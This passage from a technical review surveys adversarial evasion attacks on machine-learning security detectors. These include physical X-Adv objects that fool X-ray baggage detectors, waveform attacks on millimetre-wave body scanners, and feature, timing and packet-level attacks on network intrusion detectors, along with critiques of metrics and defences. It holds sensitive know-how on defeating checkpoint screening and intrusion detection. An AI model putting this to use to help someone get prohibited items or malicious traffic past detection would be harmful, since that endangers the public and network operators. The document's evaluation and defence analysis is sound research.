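where $d(x)$ is the smallest change that the attack needs to make the model misclassify $x$. Inputs that the model gets wrong from the start have a distance of zero. For a detector, the tester can draw the same curve for recall by including only the threats.

Curves for two models can cross, so the choice of a single attack budget can decide which model appears better. *Wild Patterns* (2017) illustrates this with two hypothetical classifiers, one of which is more accurate without an attack but less accurate once the attack is strong enough. Scionis and colleagues found the same problem in published rankings of defended image classifiers. When they varied the budget $\epsilon$ from the benchmark's standard value, 17 defences on one image collection moved by at least five places under the $\ell_2$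 distance.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises testers to extend the curve until the attack succeeds every time. If it never does, even with an enormous budget, the attack is probably flawed.

Researchers sometimes summarise the curve by the area under it, but areas are comparable only over the same range of budgets. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) reports FGSM and PGD attacks on network detectors. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, PGD had a success rate of 74.6% and FGSM 63.7%. But PGD has the smaller normalised area, 52.9 against 64.1, because its tests stopped at 0.1 while the FGSM tests continued to 0.3, where attacks are easier.

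### When F1 is still useful

F1 suits problems with one class of interest and a vast number of other items. *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (2020) gives fraud detection as an example, since the number of legitimate payments that nobody flagged can be huge and is of little use to an investigator. Even Powers, who thinks F1 is unsuitable for most purposes, accepts it when only one class matters.

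It also works for a before-and-after comparison on a single test set, with the same threshold and the same harmless items. The number of false alarms then stays constant, so F1 can only fall if recall falls. A reader can even recover the recall. If the test set has $T$ threats and the detector raises $FP$ false alarms, then

$$TP = \frac{F_1\,(T + FP)}{2 - F_1}.$$

An F1 of 0.537, with 1,000 threats and 90 false alarms, means the attacked detector caught 400 threats, a recall of 40%. The reader can then put that recall and the false-alarm rate into the base-rate formula to estimate F1 for a site where threats are much rarer. Readers cannot do either calculation if a paper reports F1 without the number of threats and false alarms.

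## How much do baggage and body scanners lose, and what restores them?

Security checkpoints mainly use X-ray machines to scan bags and millimetre-wave scanners, which use radio waves that pass through clothing, to scan people. Researchers have tested evasion attacks on both. The best-known attack on X-ray detectors cut their scores by roughly 70%, and the most effective defence against it recovered about 65% of that loss. These figures come from research detectors because scanner manufacturers keep their detection software secret.

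### How software reads an X-ray image

A camera records light that bounces off surfaces. An X-ray scanner sends a beam through the bag and measures how much of it reaches the other side. If a beam of intensity $I_0$ passes through a thickness $x$ of one material, the intensity that remains is

$$I = I_0 \, e^{-\mu x},$$

where the attenuation coefficient $\mu$ depends on the material's density and chemical make-up.

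Attackers who want to fool a camera usually print a pattern and attach it to a surface. The formula shows why this fails on an X-ray machine. If a material absorbs half the beam over 10 millimetres, $\mu$ is about 0.069 per millimetre. A printed layer of similar material, 0.01 millimetres thick, would absorb only 0.07% of the beam, too little for the pattern to show. Its colours would not show either, because the colours on an operator's screen have nothing to do with visible light, as Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*. Most scanners measure the beam at more than one energy, which helps to distinguish types of material, and software gives each type a colour from a fixed table.

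The same physics makes bag scans hard to read even without an attack. If a ray passes through several objects, their values of $\mu x$ add up and the scanner records a single number for all of them. An X-ray image therefore shows the objects in a bag on top of one another, whereas a photograph shows only what is in front.

A detector is usually a neural network that draws labelled boxes on the coloured image. Researchers rate it by its mean average precision (mAP). In the results below, a box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together.

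### Scores without an attack

Cani and colleagues trained ten detectors on six public image collections under the same conditions. The table shows the best mAP (%) on each collection.

| Collection | Images | Contents | Best mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPIXray | 8,885 | Cutting tools, partly covered by other items | 92.8 |
| SIXray | 11,401 | Bags from subway stations | 90.6 |
| PIDray | 47,677 | Includes deliberately hidden items | 90.2 |
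| HiXray | 45,364 | Airport bags with everyday objects | 85.7 |
| CLCXray | 9,565 | Blades and liquid containers | 77.2 |
| EDS | 14,219 | Bags scanned on three different machines | 65.3 |

The EDS score is the lowest because the EDS rules require researchers to train a detector on one machine's images and test it on another's. The ten detectors scored between 41.6 and 65.3. A change of scanner can therefore lower scores severely without any attacker, and an operator who buys a detector tested on other equipment may start from a much lower score than advertised.

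Recent papers report slightly higher scores on their own test sets. *Balanced X-ray Security Dataset and Enhanced YOLO for Contraband Detection* (2025) reports 93.6, and *CRaFT-XDet* (Hossain, Mahin and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.9 on SIXray and 81.7 on HiXray without retraining. The HiXray figure is hard to believe because most of HiXray's classes, such as laptops and mobile phones, are not among the prohibited items that SIXray labels.

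All these scores are higher than the same detectors would get on the full stream of luggage, because mAP falls when threats are rarer. The original SIXray collection has more than a million images, and fewer than 1% contain a prohibited item, but the version in the table leaves out almost all of the harmless bags.

### X-Adv

In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) presented the first physical attack on detectors of prohibited items in X-ray images. The attack adds small objects to the bag, and their design is optimised using the gradients of a detector the attacker can inspect. The prohibited item stays visible in the scan.

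X-Adv is a problem-space attack because it changes the real bag. For comparison, the researchers took an older attack developed for photographs and adapted it to simulated X-ray images. The older attack was weaker than X-Adv, and no real object could have produced the images it needed.

Liu and colleagues first tested X-Adv digitally, by adding simulated objects to OPIXray images. The objects took up about 2% of each image. They attacked two general-purpose detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, and two built for X-ray images, DOAM and LIM.

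| Detector | Clean mAP | Objects added, not optimised | X-Adv | X-Adv built on another detector (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72.23 | 61.46 | 19.20 | 36.32 |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.92 | 53.05 | 23.33 | 29.02 |
| DOAM | 74.02 | 67.79 | 23.05 | 46.03 |
| LIM | 73.07 | 66.44 | 22.46 | 44.33 |

In the control (third column), extra clutter alone lowered the detectors' scores by 6 to 12 points, so most of the drop under attack came from the optimisation. DOAM, for example, lost 51 points under attack but only 6 from clutter alone.

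The transfer attacks in the last column did about two-thirds as much damage as direct attacks. But all four detectors extract visual features with the same older network, VGG-16, and attacks may transfer less well to newer designs. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) found that modern attacks on photographs transferred poorly to detectors based on transformers, a newer type of network. One such detector had the best average score in the comparison by Cani and colleagues. The findings of Winter and colleagues are only suggestive for baggage, because they tested faint changes spread over whole photographs and left out attacks that add objects.

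Performance fell less on HiXray, by about 28 points on average compared with 49 on OPIXray. Laptop detection was almost unaffected. Liu and colleagues suggest that a laptop fills so much of the image that the detector still has plenty of information to detect it.

### What the fall in mAP means at a checkpoint

*X-Adv* reports mAP, the usual measure for detectors that draw boxes, rather than F1. Calculating F1 requires counts of correct boxes, false boxes and missed items at a single confidence threshold. Hossain and colleagues give these counts for a version of their detector that labels every item simply as a threat. It found 1,697 items, missed 110 and drew 521 false boxes, which gives an F1 of 0.84. Liu and colleagues do not give a full set of counts under attack, and F1 cannot be calculated from mAP.

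The missing counts matter because mAP can fall either when the detector misses an item or when it mislabels one. In the main version of X-Adv, the attacker succeeds if the detector gives the item any wrong label. All five classes in OPIXray are cutting tools, so if the detector calls a folding knife a utility knife, its mAP falls, but an alarm still sounds and a guard still opens the bag.

Liu and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that tries to make the detector classify everything as background. It lowered DOAM's mAP only to 38.82, compared with 23.05 for the other version, but it made DOAM miss more items (1,632 instead of 1,274, counting only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.8). An operator who compared the two attacks by mAP would therefore have prepared for the less dangerous one. According to Cani and colleagues, the standard OPIXray test set has 1,772 items, so if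 Liu and colleagues used that set, the miss rates are 92% and 72%. A threshold of 0.8 is strict, and the detector would probably have missed some of these items without an attack.

### Tests on a real scanner

For the physical test, Liu and colleagues made the objects, packed them with belongings borrowed from staff and students, and put the bags through a commercial scanner of a type common at stations and airports. They then ran three detectors on the 80 attacked images they collected. The objects had been optimised against a different model, so this was a transfer attack.

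| Detector | Clean | Objects as the attack intended | Objects slightly moved | Objects placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | 91.35 | 33.16 | 50.97 | 76.17 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.35 | 24.67 | 57.38 | 75.57 |
| LIM | 96.20 | 29.46 | 51.38 | 77.26 |

(The clean scores are higher than on OPIXray because the detectors and test images come from a different collection with four classes.)

The attack was almost as effective on a real machine as in simulation, where DOAM scored 30.28 on digital versions of the same 80 images. But it depended heavily on the bag's contents staying in place. With random placement, DOAM lost only 15 points, about a quarter of the 58 it lost at worst. A bag's contents shift when people carry it and lay it on a belt, so the realistic loss probably lies between these figures. The sample is also small, with about 20 images for each of the four classes, so a handful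 of bags could noticeably change a class's score.

Liu and colleagues used a commercial scanner, but its manufacturer's detection software was a business secret, so they tested the attack on their own Faster R-CNN instead. They showed that the attack can fool research detectors through a real scanner's images. This is narrower than their claim that even commercial systems "can still be easily deceived". How a vendor's detector would respond is unknown. It might be trained on far more bags, or it might share the same weakness.

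The researchers released their scans as a public dataset called XAD, which has 4,537 clean training images and 1,050 test images. For the test images, they scanned 210 arrangements of items five times each, once clean and once at each of four levels of attack severity. DOAM's mAP fell from 91.74 on the clean scans to 72.98, 50.10, 30.83 and 27.50 as severity increased. These scores give a rough version of the curve over perturbation budgets described earlier, with a drop of only 3.33 points between the last two levels.

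Developers can use XAD to test a new detector against real attacked scans without building an attack themselves. Two of the later studies did not use it. Cani and colleagues list XAD among the public collections but leave it out of their comparison. Hossain and colleagues cite *X-Adv* and add a training term meant to improve robustness to perturbations, but they report scores only for unattacked images. Their score of 93.9 therefore does not show how the detector would perform against X-Adv.

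### Defences against X-Adv

Liu and colleagues tested three defences. The simplest was data augmentation, in which they added random patches to half of the training images so that the detector learned to find prohibited items despite the additions. The patches were unoptimised and only roughly resembled the attack's objects. DOAM's score under attack rose from 23.05 to 46.69, a recovery fraction of 46%, and its clean score hardly changed.

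The second defence was adversarial training, using a method called RobustDet with an SSD detector. After training on X-Adv images, the detector scored 53.47 under attack. The researchers did not list an undefended score beside this result, but the closest match is the ordinary SSD from the earlier experiment. Measured against that detector, the recovery fraction is about 65%.

| Defence | Test images | Clean, before and after defence | Attacked, before and after defence | Recovery |
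|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patches (DOAM) | Digital | 74.06 → 73.94 | 23.05 → 46.69 | 46% |
| Random patches (DOAM) | Real scanner | 91.35 → 90.57 | 33.16 → 51.16 | 31% |
| Training on X-Adv (SSD) | Digital | 72.23 → 73.49 | 19.20 → 53.47 | 65% |
| Training on X-Adv (SSD) | Real scanner | not given → 91.12 | not given → 59.15 | unknown |

Both defences barely lower detection scores when there is no attack, which is a strong argument for using them. But their benefit seems to shrink on real scans. The recovery from random patches fell from 46% to 31%. The recovery from adversarial training can only be estimated, because there is no undefended SSD score on the real scanner. Using any of the three detectors tested there as a substitute gives a recovery between 44% and 49%. These figures are based on averages across classes, and individual classes vary widely. After adversarial training,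 one class scored 89.18 under attack on the real scanner and another scored 17.54.

Training on a different attack helped very little. A detector trained on PGD images, which have faint changes to every pixel, remained vulnerable to X-Adv. In two of the five classes it scored lower under attack than the undefended SSD (20.19 versus 24.11, and 5.32 versus 13.37). Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between faint changes across the whole image and a solid object in one place. If that plausible explanation is right, a detector trained on X-Adv might be just as exposed to the next kind of attack. Winter and colleagues found that training on a mixture of strong attacks with different aims protected object detectors for photographs better than training on any single attack, and a scanner manufacturer could try the same approach.

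A second possible reason for the PGD result is that RobustDet itself is weak. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) retested it on ordinary photographs, using its designers' code and trained model. The designers had reported a score of 41.5 under a PGD attack. When Li and colleagues kept the same perturbation budget and changed only the attack's step size, the score fell to 0.7, lower than the 1.3 of an undefended detector. RobustDet includes a component that distinguishes attacked images from clean ones and adjusts the network accordingly. Li and colleagues found that this component detected large changes but that an attack could evade it by taking several small steps.

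This finding bears directly on the 65% recovery, because Liu and colleagues do not state that they optimised X-Adv afresh against the defended detector, as an attacker who knew about the defence would. The same is true of their test with random patches. They do state that the objects used in testing were different from those used in training, which rules out simple memorisation. But if they reused objects designed for an undefended detector, the test was a transfer attack, and transfer attacks were already weaker when no defence was in place. DOAM scored 23.05 against objects designed for it and an average of 46.03 against objects designed for other detectors, which is almost the same as the 46.69 it reached with random patches. Part of the apparent recovery could therefore come from a mismatch between the attack and the model. Until someone repeats the test with an adaptive attack, 46% and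 65% are best read as upper estimates.

Li and colleagues also found a more dependable way to train. A detector's backbone, the part that extracts visual features, usually starts out trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. They used a backbone that had already been through adversarial training at that stage, then trained the whole detector on attacks. The results for Faster R-CNN on photographs, under an attack on the defended model itself, were:

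| Training | Clean score | Attacked score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | – |
| On attacks, ordinary backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 | 24% |
| On attacks, robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 40% |

These gains are smaller than those against X-Adv and come with a loss of at least 10 points on clean images. The comparison is loose because the images and attacks differ. But when attackers can adapt to the defence, a robust detector usually performs somewhat worse on clean images, so a defence that seems to avoid this loss should be tested more rigorously.

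### A detector for attacked images

The third defence leaves the baggage detector unchanged and adds a classifier to detect attacked images. Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on images from an older attack and tested it on X-Adv images. Its accuracy was only 62.66% on OPIXray and 76.73% on HiXray, and they concluded that it failed to generalise.

The same results suggest that the classifier's low accuracy comes from its decision threshold rather than a failure to recognise the new attack. Its AUROC on OPIXray was 97.99%, which means it almost always gave an attacked image a higher score than a clean one.

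A short calculation confirms this. Let $A$ be the average of the classifier's accuracy on attacked images and its accuracy on clean ones, at the best possible threshold. Whatever the scores look like, the AUROC sets a minimum for $A$:

$$A \geq 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1 - \text{AUROC}}{2}}.$$

With an AUROC of 0.9799, some threshold would have raised the average accuracy to about 90% or more. The threshold in use was probably suited to the older attack, whose images may have received different scores. For instance, if half the test set was clean and half attacked, a classifier that cleared every clean image but caught only a quarter of the attacked ones would have an accuracy of 62.5%.

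An operator could correct this without examples of the new attack, by using a few thousand ordinary bags to set the false-alarm rate at, say, 1%. The classifier's recall at that rate would still have to be measured directly. An AUROC of 98% is compatible with almost any recall at such a low false-alarm rate, because the missing 2% could all lie in that range. The attacked images in this test were designed to fool DOAM, and an attacker who knew about the classifier could try to fool both.

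Even so, this defence suits a checkpoint better than its accuracy suggests, because the classifier can send a bag to a person who will open it without identifying what is inside.

### Body scanners

A millimetre-wave scanner sends out radio waves, records the echoes from many positions and uses an algorithm to reconstruct an image from them. An attacker can therefore corrupt the image before it reaches any detector. In *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who falsifies the reconstructed image by interfering with the signal the scanner receives. They tested ten reconstruction algorithms, five classical and five based on machine learning. The attacker tried to hide an object in some tests and to replace it with a different one in others.

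The researchers measured success with SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. An attack counts as successful if the reconstructed image resembles the attacker's chosen image more than it resembles the true one. The table gives averages over each group of five algorithms.

| Attack | Classical: similarity to true image | Classical: similarity to attacker's image | Learned: similarity to true image | Learned: similarity to attacker's image |
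|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide, no power limit | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Hide, low power | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Replace, no power limit | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Replace, low power | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

With no limit on the attacker's power, both the classical and the learned algorithms produced false images, but hiding an object from the learned ones took about 20 times as much power on average. At low power, the attack still worked on the classical algorithms, while the learned ones produced images closer to the truth. Dorje and colleagues call this surprising, since neural networks have a reputation for being the fragile part of a system. The comparison is weakened by the fact that three of the five learned algorithms worked only on simulated data, so the two groups were not tested in quite the same way.

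These results are weaker evidence about airports than the X-ray results. Dorje and colleagues recorded real signals in a laboratory, then simulated the attacks. The targets were ten objects rather than people, and a single high-resolution scan could take hours. They also assumed an attacker who knows the scanner in detail and can match its timing precisely, which cheap hardware cannot yet do. They measured how similar the images were but did not run a threat detector on them, so there is no recall or F1 to compare with other systems.

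Dorje and colleagues propose four kinds of defence but tested none of them. The scanner could authenticate or randomise its signal so that an attacker cannot match it. Software could look for echoes that are inconsistent from one position to the next. Other sensors could check whether the image is physically plausible. Developers could also design reconstruction algorithms that account for attacks, much as adversarial training does for detectors.

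### The people who look at the images

Cani and colleagues report that human operators still do most X-ray inspection. Liu and colleagues say that someone using their attack would still find it hard to get a prohibited item through, because inspectors also look at the luggage. They reported their results to two companies that provide X-ray inspection and to an airport that uses it, and advised the airport to pay attention to how it uses human inspectors.

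The argument is reasonable for X-Adv, because the prohibited item remains visible and the attack exploits weaknesses of neural networks that people do not share, but it doesn't rest on a measurement. Cani and colleagues justify automating inspection on the grounds that the work is monotonous and stressful, and that fatigue, poor training and overload lead to mistakes. An inspector may also look less closely at a bag if the software has marked nothing in it.

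The harm from a successful attack therefore depends on how the checkpoint uses the software's output. If an inspector examines every image, then when the detector misses an item, the inspector loses a helpful prompt but still sees the image. But if the software clears some bags by itself, nobody looks at the ones it wrongly clears.

Human review offers less protection against the attack on body scanners, because the image itself is false and Dorje and colleagues designed the attack to mislead people as well as software. A physical search does not depend on the image, so searching some passengers at random, whatever the scanner shows, would still give the checkpoint a chance of finding the item.

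## How much do network intrusion detectors lose?

A network intrusion detector monitors traffic and raises an alarm when a connection resembles an attack. When researchers altered the numbers these detectors take as input, F1 fell from above 0.99 to below 0.3, and in one test to 0.12. When they altered the traffic itself, the results ranged from almost no effect to almost complete evasion. Much of this variation seems to come from differences in what each attacker could change.

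### From packets to a verdict

Computers send data in packets. Monitoring software groups the packets of one connection into a flow and summarises them in a row of numbers called a flow record. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the records made by CICFlowMeter, a common tool for this. Five entries identify the connection: the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports (numbers that usually indicate a service, such as 80 for web traffic), and the protocol. The rest are statistics about packet lengths, packet counts, timing and speed. Most deep-learning detectors rely on the statistics because the identifiers do not describe how the traffic behaves.

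Suppose a connection consists of four packets of 60, 60, 1,500 and 60 bytes, sent at 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 seconds. The table shows part of the connection's record before and after the sender delays the last packet by 0.1 seconds.

| Feature | Original | Last packet delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Packets | 4 | 4 |
| Total bytes | 1,680 | 1,680 |
| Mean packet length (bytes) | 420 | 420 |
| Duration (s) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
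| Mean gap between packets (s) | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| Longest gap (s) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Bytes per second | 16,800 | 8,400 |
| Packets per second | 40 | 20 |

A trained model takes the whole record, usually several dozen numbers, and returns a label such as "benign" or "port scan".

Adding one delay changed five of the features together, a link that a feature-space attack can ignore. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) notes that to lengthen a real flow, an attacker has to reprogram the malware to wait between packets.

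The attacker also cannot directly control part of the record. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) points out that packet-length statistics and byte rates depend partly on the victim's replies. The attacker can influence these features only through the packets it sends.

### Three detectors under FGSM and PGD

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, attacked three detectors trained on the same dataset, ACI-IoT-2023. It contains 1.23 million flows from a network of smart devices, each with 30 features and labelled as benign or as one of 11 kinds of attack. The researchers trained the detectors on 80% of the flows and tested them on the remaining 246,283.

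One model was a random forest, which combines at least a hundred decision trees. Each tree classifies a flow using a series of threshold tests, such as whether it lasted more than two seconds, and the forest returns the most common answer. The second was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is designed for sequences. Raj and colleagues call the third a convolutional network, a type best known for its use in image recognition.

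They attacked the two neural networks with full knowledge of each, using FGSM and a 40-step PGD at three perturbation budgets. They attacked the forest with the adversarial examples built against the convolutional network, because the forest's threshold tests have no gradient to follow. The table gives accuracy, then weighted F1, both in per cent.

| Attack | Budget ε | Convolutional | LSTM | Random forest |
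|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.1 / 99.2 | 99.4 / 99.4 | 99.98 / 99.98 |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 95.5 / 96.0 | 85.0 / 87.2 | 26.8 / 11.6 |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 56.1 / 59.3 | 58.3 / 56.9 | 26.6 / 11.2 |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 49.5 / 48.7 | 51.3 / 48.1 | 26.6 / 11.2 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 85.4 / 88.7 | 68.6 / 73.1 | 26.9 / 11.8 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 45.3 / 47.5 | 49.0 / 48.3 | 26.6 / 11.2 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.7 / 28.6 | 29.6 / 25.0 | 28.0 / 13.9 |

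Under the weakest FGSM attack, the performance drop rate was 88% for the forest, 12% for the LSTM and 3% for the convolutional network. The forest had the best score on clean data but failed worst under attack, which Raj and colleagues call the "False Champion Problem". They conclude that high accuracy on clean data can mislead buyers, and they recommend convolutional networks for detectors that attackers may try to evade.

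The losses also varied by type of attack. Detectors' F1 fell by up to 78% for reconnaissance, in which an intruder scans a network for machines and weaknesses, but by 0.04% for brute-force attacks, which guess passwords repeatedly. Raj and colleagues do not state which model or budget produced either figure, so the comparison is only a rough guide to which attacks are easier to disguise.

The paper supports this claim with a score called CLEVER, which normally estimates the smallest change that would make a particular model fail. Reconnaissance classes scored below 1.5 and brute-force classes above 8.0. But the paper's formula is just the average distance between flows of the same class. It doesn't include the model, so all three detectors would get the same score.

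Weighted F1 also gives little weight to the rarest classes. The test set has 142 UDP floods and one case of ARP spoofing, in which one machine impersonates another on a local network. Macro-F1, which counts every class equally, can be calculated from the per-class scores. On clean data it is 0.91 for the forest, 0.88 for the LSTM and 0.86 for the convolutional network. The convolutional network, which was the recommended model, was therefore the weakest on rare attacks even on unaltered traffic.

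### Should operators prefer the convolutional network?

The recommendation does not follow from these results. The network called convolutional has six hidden layers, all fully connected, whereas a convolutional layer would apply the same small set of weights along the whole input. The test therefore provides no evidence about convolution.

The convolutional network's advantage over the LSTM is also narrow. It was well ahead at a budget of 0.01. In the other four tests the LSTM had higher accuracy, though the convolutional network had the higher F1 in three of them. Under the strongest attack, the accuracies of all three models were within two points of one another.

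The claim that accuracy and robustness move in opposite directions rests on three models whose clean accuracies differ by less than one point. Even if accuracy and robustness were unrelated, three models would rank in exactly reversed order one time in six. The forest is enough to support the weaker claim that a near-perfect clean score does not guarantee robustness, because that requires only one counterexample.

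The forest's collapse is harder to interpret. Transfer cannot excuse it, because transfer usually weakens an attack. The scores themselves give a clue. On this test set, a model that labelled every flow benign would have an accuracy of 26.9% and a weighted F1 of 11.4%, almost exactly what the forest scored. If that is what happened, the forest missed nearly every attack. (The paper's results by category do not quite fit this explanation. They put the forest's F1 for benign traffic below 0.4, and a model that always answered "benign" would score 0.42.)

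Raj and colleagues attribute the collapse to the forest's sharp thresholds, which a tiny change can cross. The 30 features suggest another explanation, because they include the timestamp, both port numbers and the Flow ID, which labels the individual connection. Researchers who record such datasets usually launch each attack at a set time from a few machines, so a model can score well by learning the attack times and the machines involved. Such a forest would score almost perfectly on test flows from the same recording, but a small shift in those few features could make it fail.

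The budgets were also larger than they look. Raj and colleagues describe the smallest, 0.01, as 1% of each feature's range, but they had standardised the features, so it is 0.01 standard deviations. If port numbers were spread evenly over their possible range, that would be 189 ports, enough to turn an attack on port 80 into an attack on port 269. Raj and colleagues also converted Flow IDs to whole numbers. With a million different IDs, the same budget would move a flow about 2,900 places along the list, to an unrelated connection.

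Timing features have a similar problem, because a few very long flows can inflate the standard deviation. If most flows lasted a millisecond but the standard deviation was 10 seconds, a budget of 0.01 would make a typical flow about 100 times longer. Raj and colleagues argue that an attacker could plausibly make changes of this size, but they concede that the attacks produce "broken network packet samples".

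Retraining the forest without the identifiers and the timestamp, then repeating the attack, would take little effort and help to separate the explanations. Random noise would be another useful control, because if noise alone broke the forest, its weakness would be general and would cause trouble even without an attacker. Raj and colleagues did add noise of the same three sizes, to imitate drifting traffic. They do not give the scores, but they rate the forest unsuitable for networks whose traffic drifts.

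Much of the drop in F1 may not come from missed attacks. The researchers altered every test flow, including benign ones, which attackers have no reason to disguise, and F1 fell most on benign traffic for both neural networks. As with the knives in the X-ray tests, mistaking one kind of attack for another also lowers F1, even though the detector still raises an alarm. The overall scores do not show what share of attack flows the detector labelled benign, which an operator would want to know.

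### One change for every flow

A two-class test avoids the problem of mislabelled attacks. In *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked a detector that only separates benign from malicious flows. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good decisions. Once trained, it works like any other classifier. A network with four hidden layers calculates a value for each of the two labels, and the detector chooses the label with the higher value.

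FGSM and PGD calculate a separate change for each input. Zhang and colleagues instead looked for a universal perturbation, a single change $u$ that an attacker works out once and applies to every malicious flow:

$$\max_{u} \; \Pr\big[\,C(x + u) = \text{benign}\,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|u\|_2 \leq \epsilon.$$

Here $C$ is the detector and $x$ is a randomly chosen malicious flow. Such a change would suit a real attacker, who could turn it into a fixed rule for padding and timing packets instead of working out a new change for each connection.

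To find $u$, the researchers searched for a change that pushes altered flows as deep into the benign region as the budget allows. If the altered flow $x + u$ lies at a distance $k$ from the nearest point that the detector would classify correctly, any other malicious flow within $k$ of $x$ will also evade detection after the same shift. A larger $k$ therefore makes one change work on more flows. The search needed only about 600 sample flows, although the researchers assumed full access to the model.

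The detector used 76 features, each scaled from 0 to 1, from CICIDS2018, a public collection of recorded traffic. At a budget of 0.04 it missed about 20% of malicious flows. At 0.09 it missed 72%, though its accuracy was still 73% because most flows in the test were benign. Above 0.13, F1 fell below 0.3. If the detector raised no false alarms, an F1 of 0.3 would mean it caught about 18% of malicious flows.

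The attack also worked on two other datasets, where the share of missed threats reached about 43% and 78%. Perturbations built on one reinforcement-learning detector also worked against others with different designs.

Zhang and colleagues took more care over realism than Raj and colleagues did. They directly changed only five features: the packet and byte counts in each direction, and the duration. They then recalculated eight features that depend on those five, such as bytes per second. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced this scheme, argues that attackers can change all five by splitting or padding packets, sending extra traffic, or adjusting timing.

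The scheme still allows impossible records. Every feature outside the 13 stays fixed, including the mean gap between packets. In the four-packet example, doubling the duration doubled the mean gap, but here the attack could double the duration without changing the mean gap. Two of the five features also describe packets that the victim sends.

A small budget can again allow a large change. If the five features shared a budget of 0.13 equally, each could move by about 0.06 of its range. Where the longest flow lasts two minutes, this would change a flow's duration by about seven seconds, which is a lot for a connection that normally takes a fraction of a second.

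### Attacks repaired to obey protocol rules

El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of an attack's success depends on impossible records. They ran FGSM and PGD against a neural network on four datasets, then passed each altered record through a repair routine before the detector classified it. The routine works in a fixed order:

1. It returns each entry to its permitted values, so that no duration is negative and the protocol is one that exists.
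2. It restores the order of related statistics. The longest packet cannot be shorter than the average, and the average cannot be shorter than the shortest packet.
3. It sets entries to zero if the protocol does not use them, such as TCP flags on a connection that does not use TCP.
4. It recalculates entries that follow from others, such as the range of packet lengths.

At a budget of 0.1, repair cut the success rate of FGSM from 63.7% to 51.5% and that of PGD from 74.6% to 58.8%, a relative reduction of about a fifth in each case. Averaged over all the budgets tested, the relative reduction was smaller, at 9.7% for FGSM and 14.9% for PGD.

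The repaired figures could overstate or understate the danger. They may understate it because neither attack took the rules into account. An attacker who searched only among valid records would not waste effort on changes that the repair undoes. El-Mahmoud and colleagues give a formula for this stronger attack but leave testing it to future work.

The figures may also overstate the danger, because a record can satisfy every rule on the list even if no real sequence of packets would produce it. El-Mahmoud and colleagues make this distinction but checked only the rules. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* reports the same limit for its own tests, which kept eight derived features consistent. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also did not check whether repair had pushed a record beyond its budget.

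### What happens when the packets change

*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) compared the same attack before and after its conversion into traffic. The target was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress benign traffic and rebuild it. It rebuilds unfamiliar traffic poorly, and a large enough error triggers an alarm.

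The attack, an existing method called PANDA, turns 235 packets into a square image with one row of bits per packet, then applies FGSM to the 32 columns that record the time since the previous packet. While the altered image stayed in memory, it clearly shifted the detector's error. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the image as an ordinary packet file and read it back in, the error returned almost to its original value.

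They attribute this to the file format, which stores times in whole microseconds and requires each packet to come after the one before. The step size probably contributed too, because a budget of 0.5 moves many of the bits halfway between 0 and 1, and each bit in a stored time must be either 0 or 1.

Attacks that work on packets from the start avoid this loss. *TANTRA* (2021) changed only the timing of malicious packets, leaving their contents and sizes alone. It trained a model on the time gaps between benign packets and used it to give the malicious packets similar gaps. Its average success rate was 99.99%.

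*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) also changes only timing, but its attacker needs neither a sample of benign traffic nor any contact with the detector. Many industrial detectors calculate statistics over fixed time windows, and the attack shifts packets just enough to move them from one window to another. With one-second windows, for example, a delay of 0.03 seconds moves a packet sent at 0.98 seconds from the first window into the second. The attack weakened a random forest, a neural network and a third model based on decision trees, but only for attacks whose flows had enough packets to redistribute. Other attacks remained about as easy to detect as before.

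Other methods give the attacker more freedom. In *PANTS*, Jin and Apostolaki (2024) searched for packet sequences that a real sender could produce and that kept their original meaning, then tried them on three network classifiers. You et al. built malicious flows one packet at a time, choosing each packet's length, delay and flags. They trained their program on the detector's responses and rewarded it for keeping the properties the attack needs, such as a high rate for a flood. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) presents NetMasquerade, which can insert extra packets and uses only the detector's verdicts, and tests it on six detectors.

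These studies report attack success rates rather than F1. A rough conversion assumes that the detector caught every threat before the attack and never raises a false alarm. If a share $s$ of the threats now gets through, the detector's F1 is $2(1 - s)/(2 - s)$.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Success rate | F1 that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
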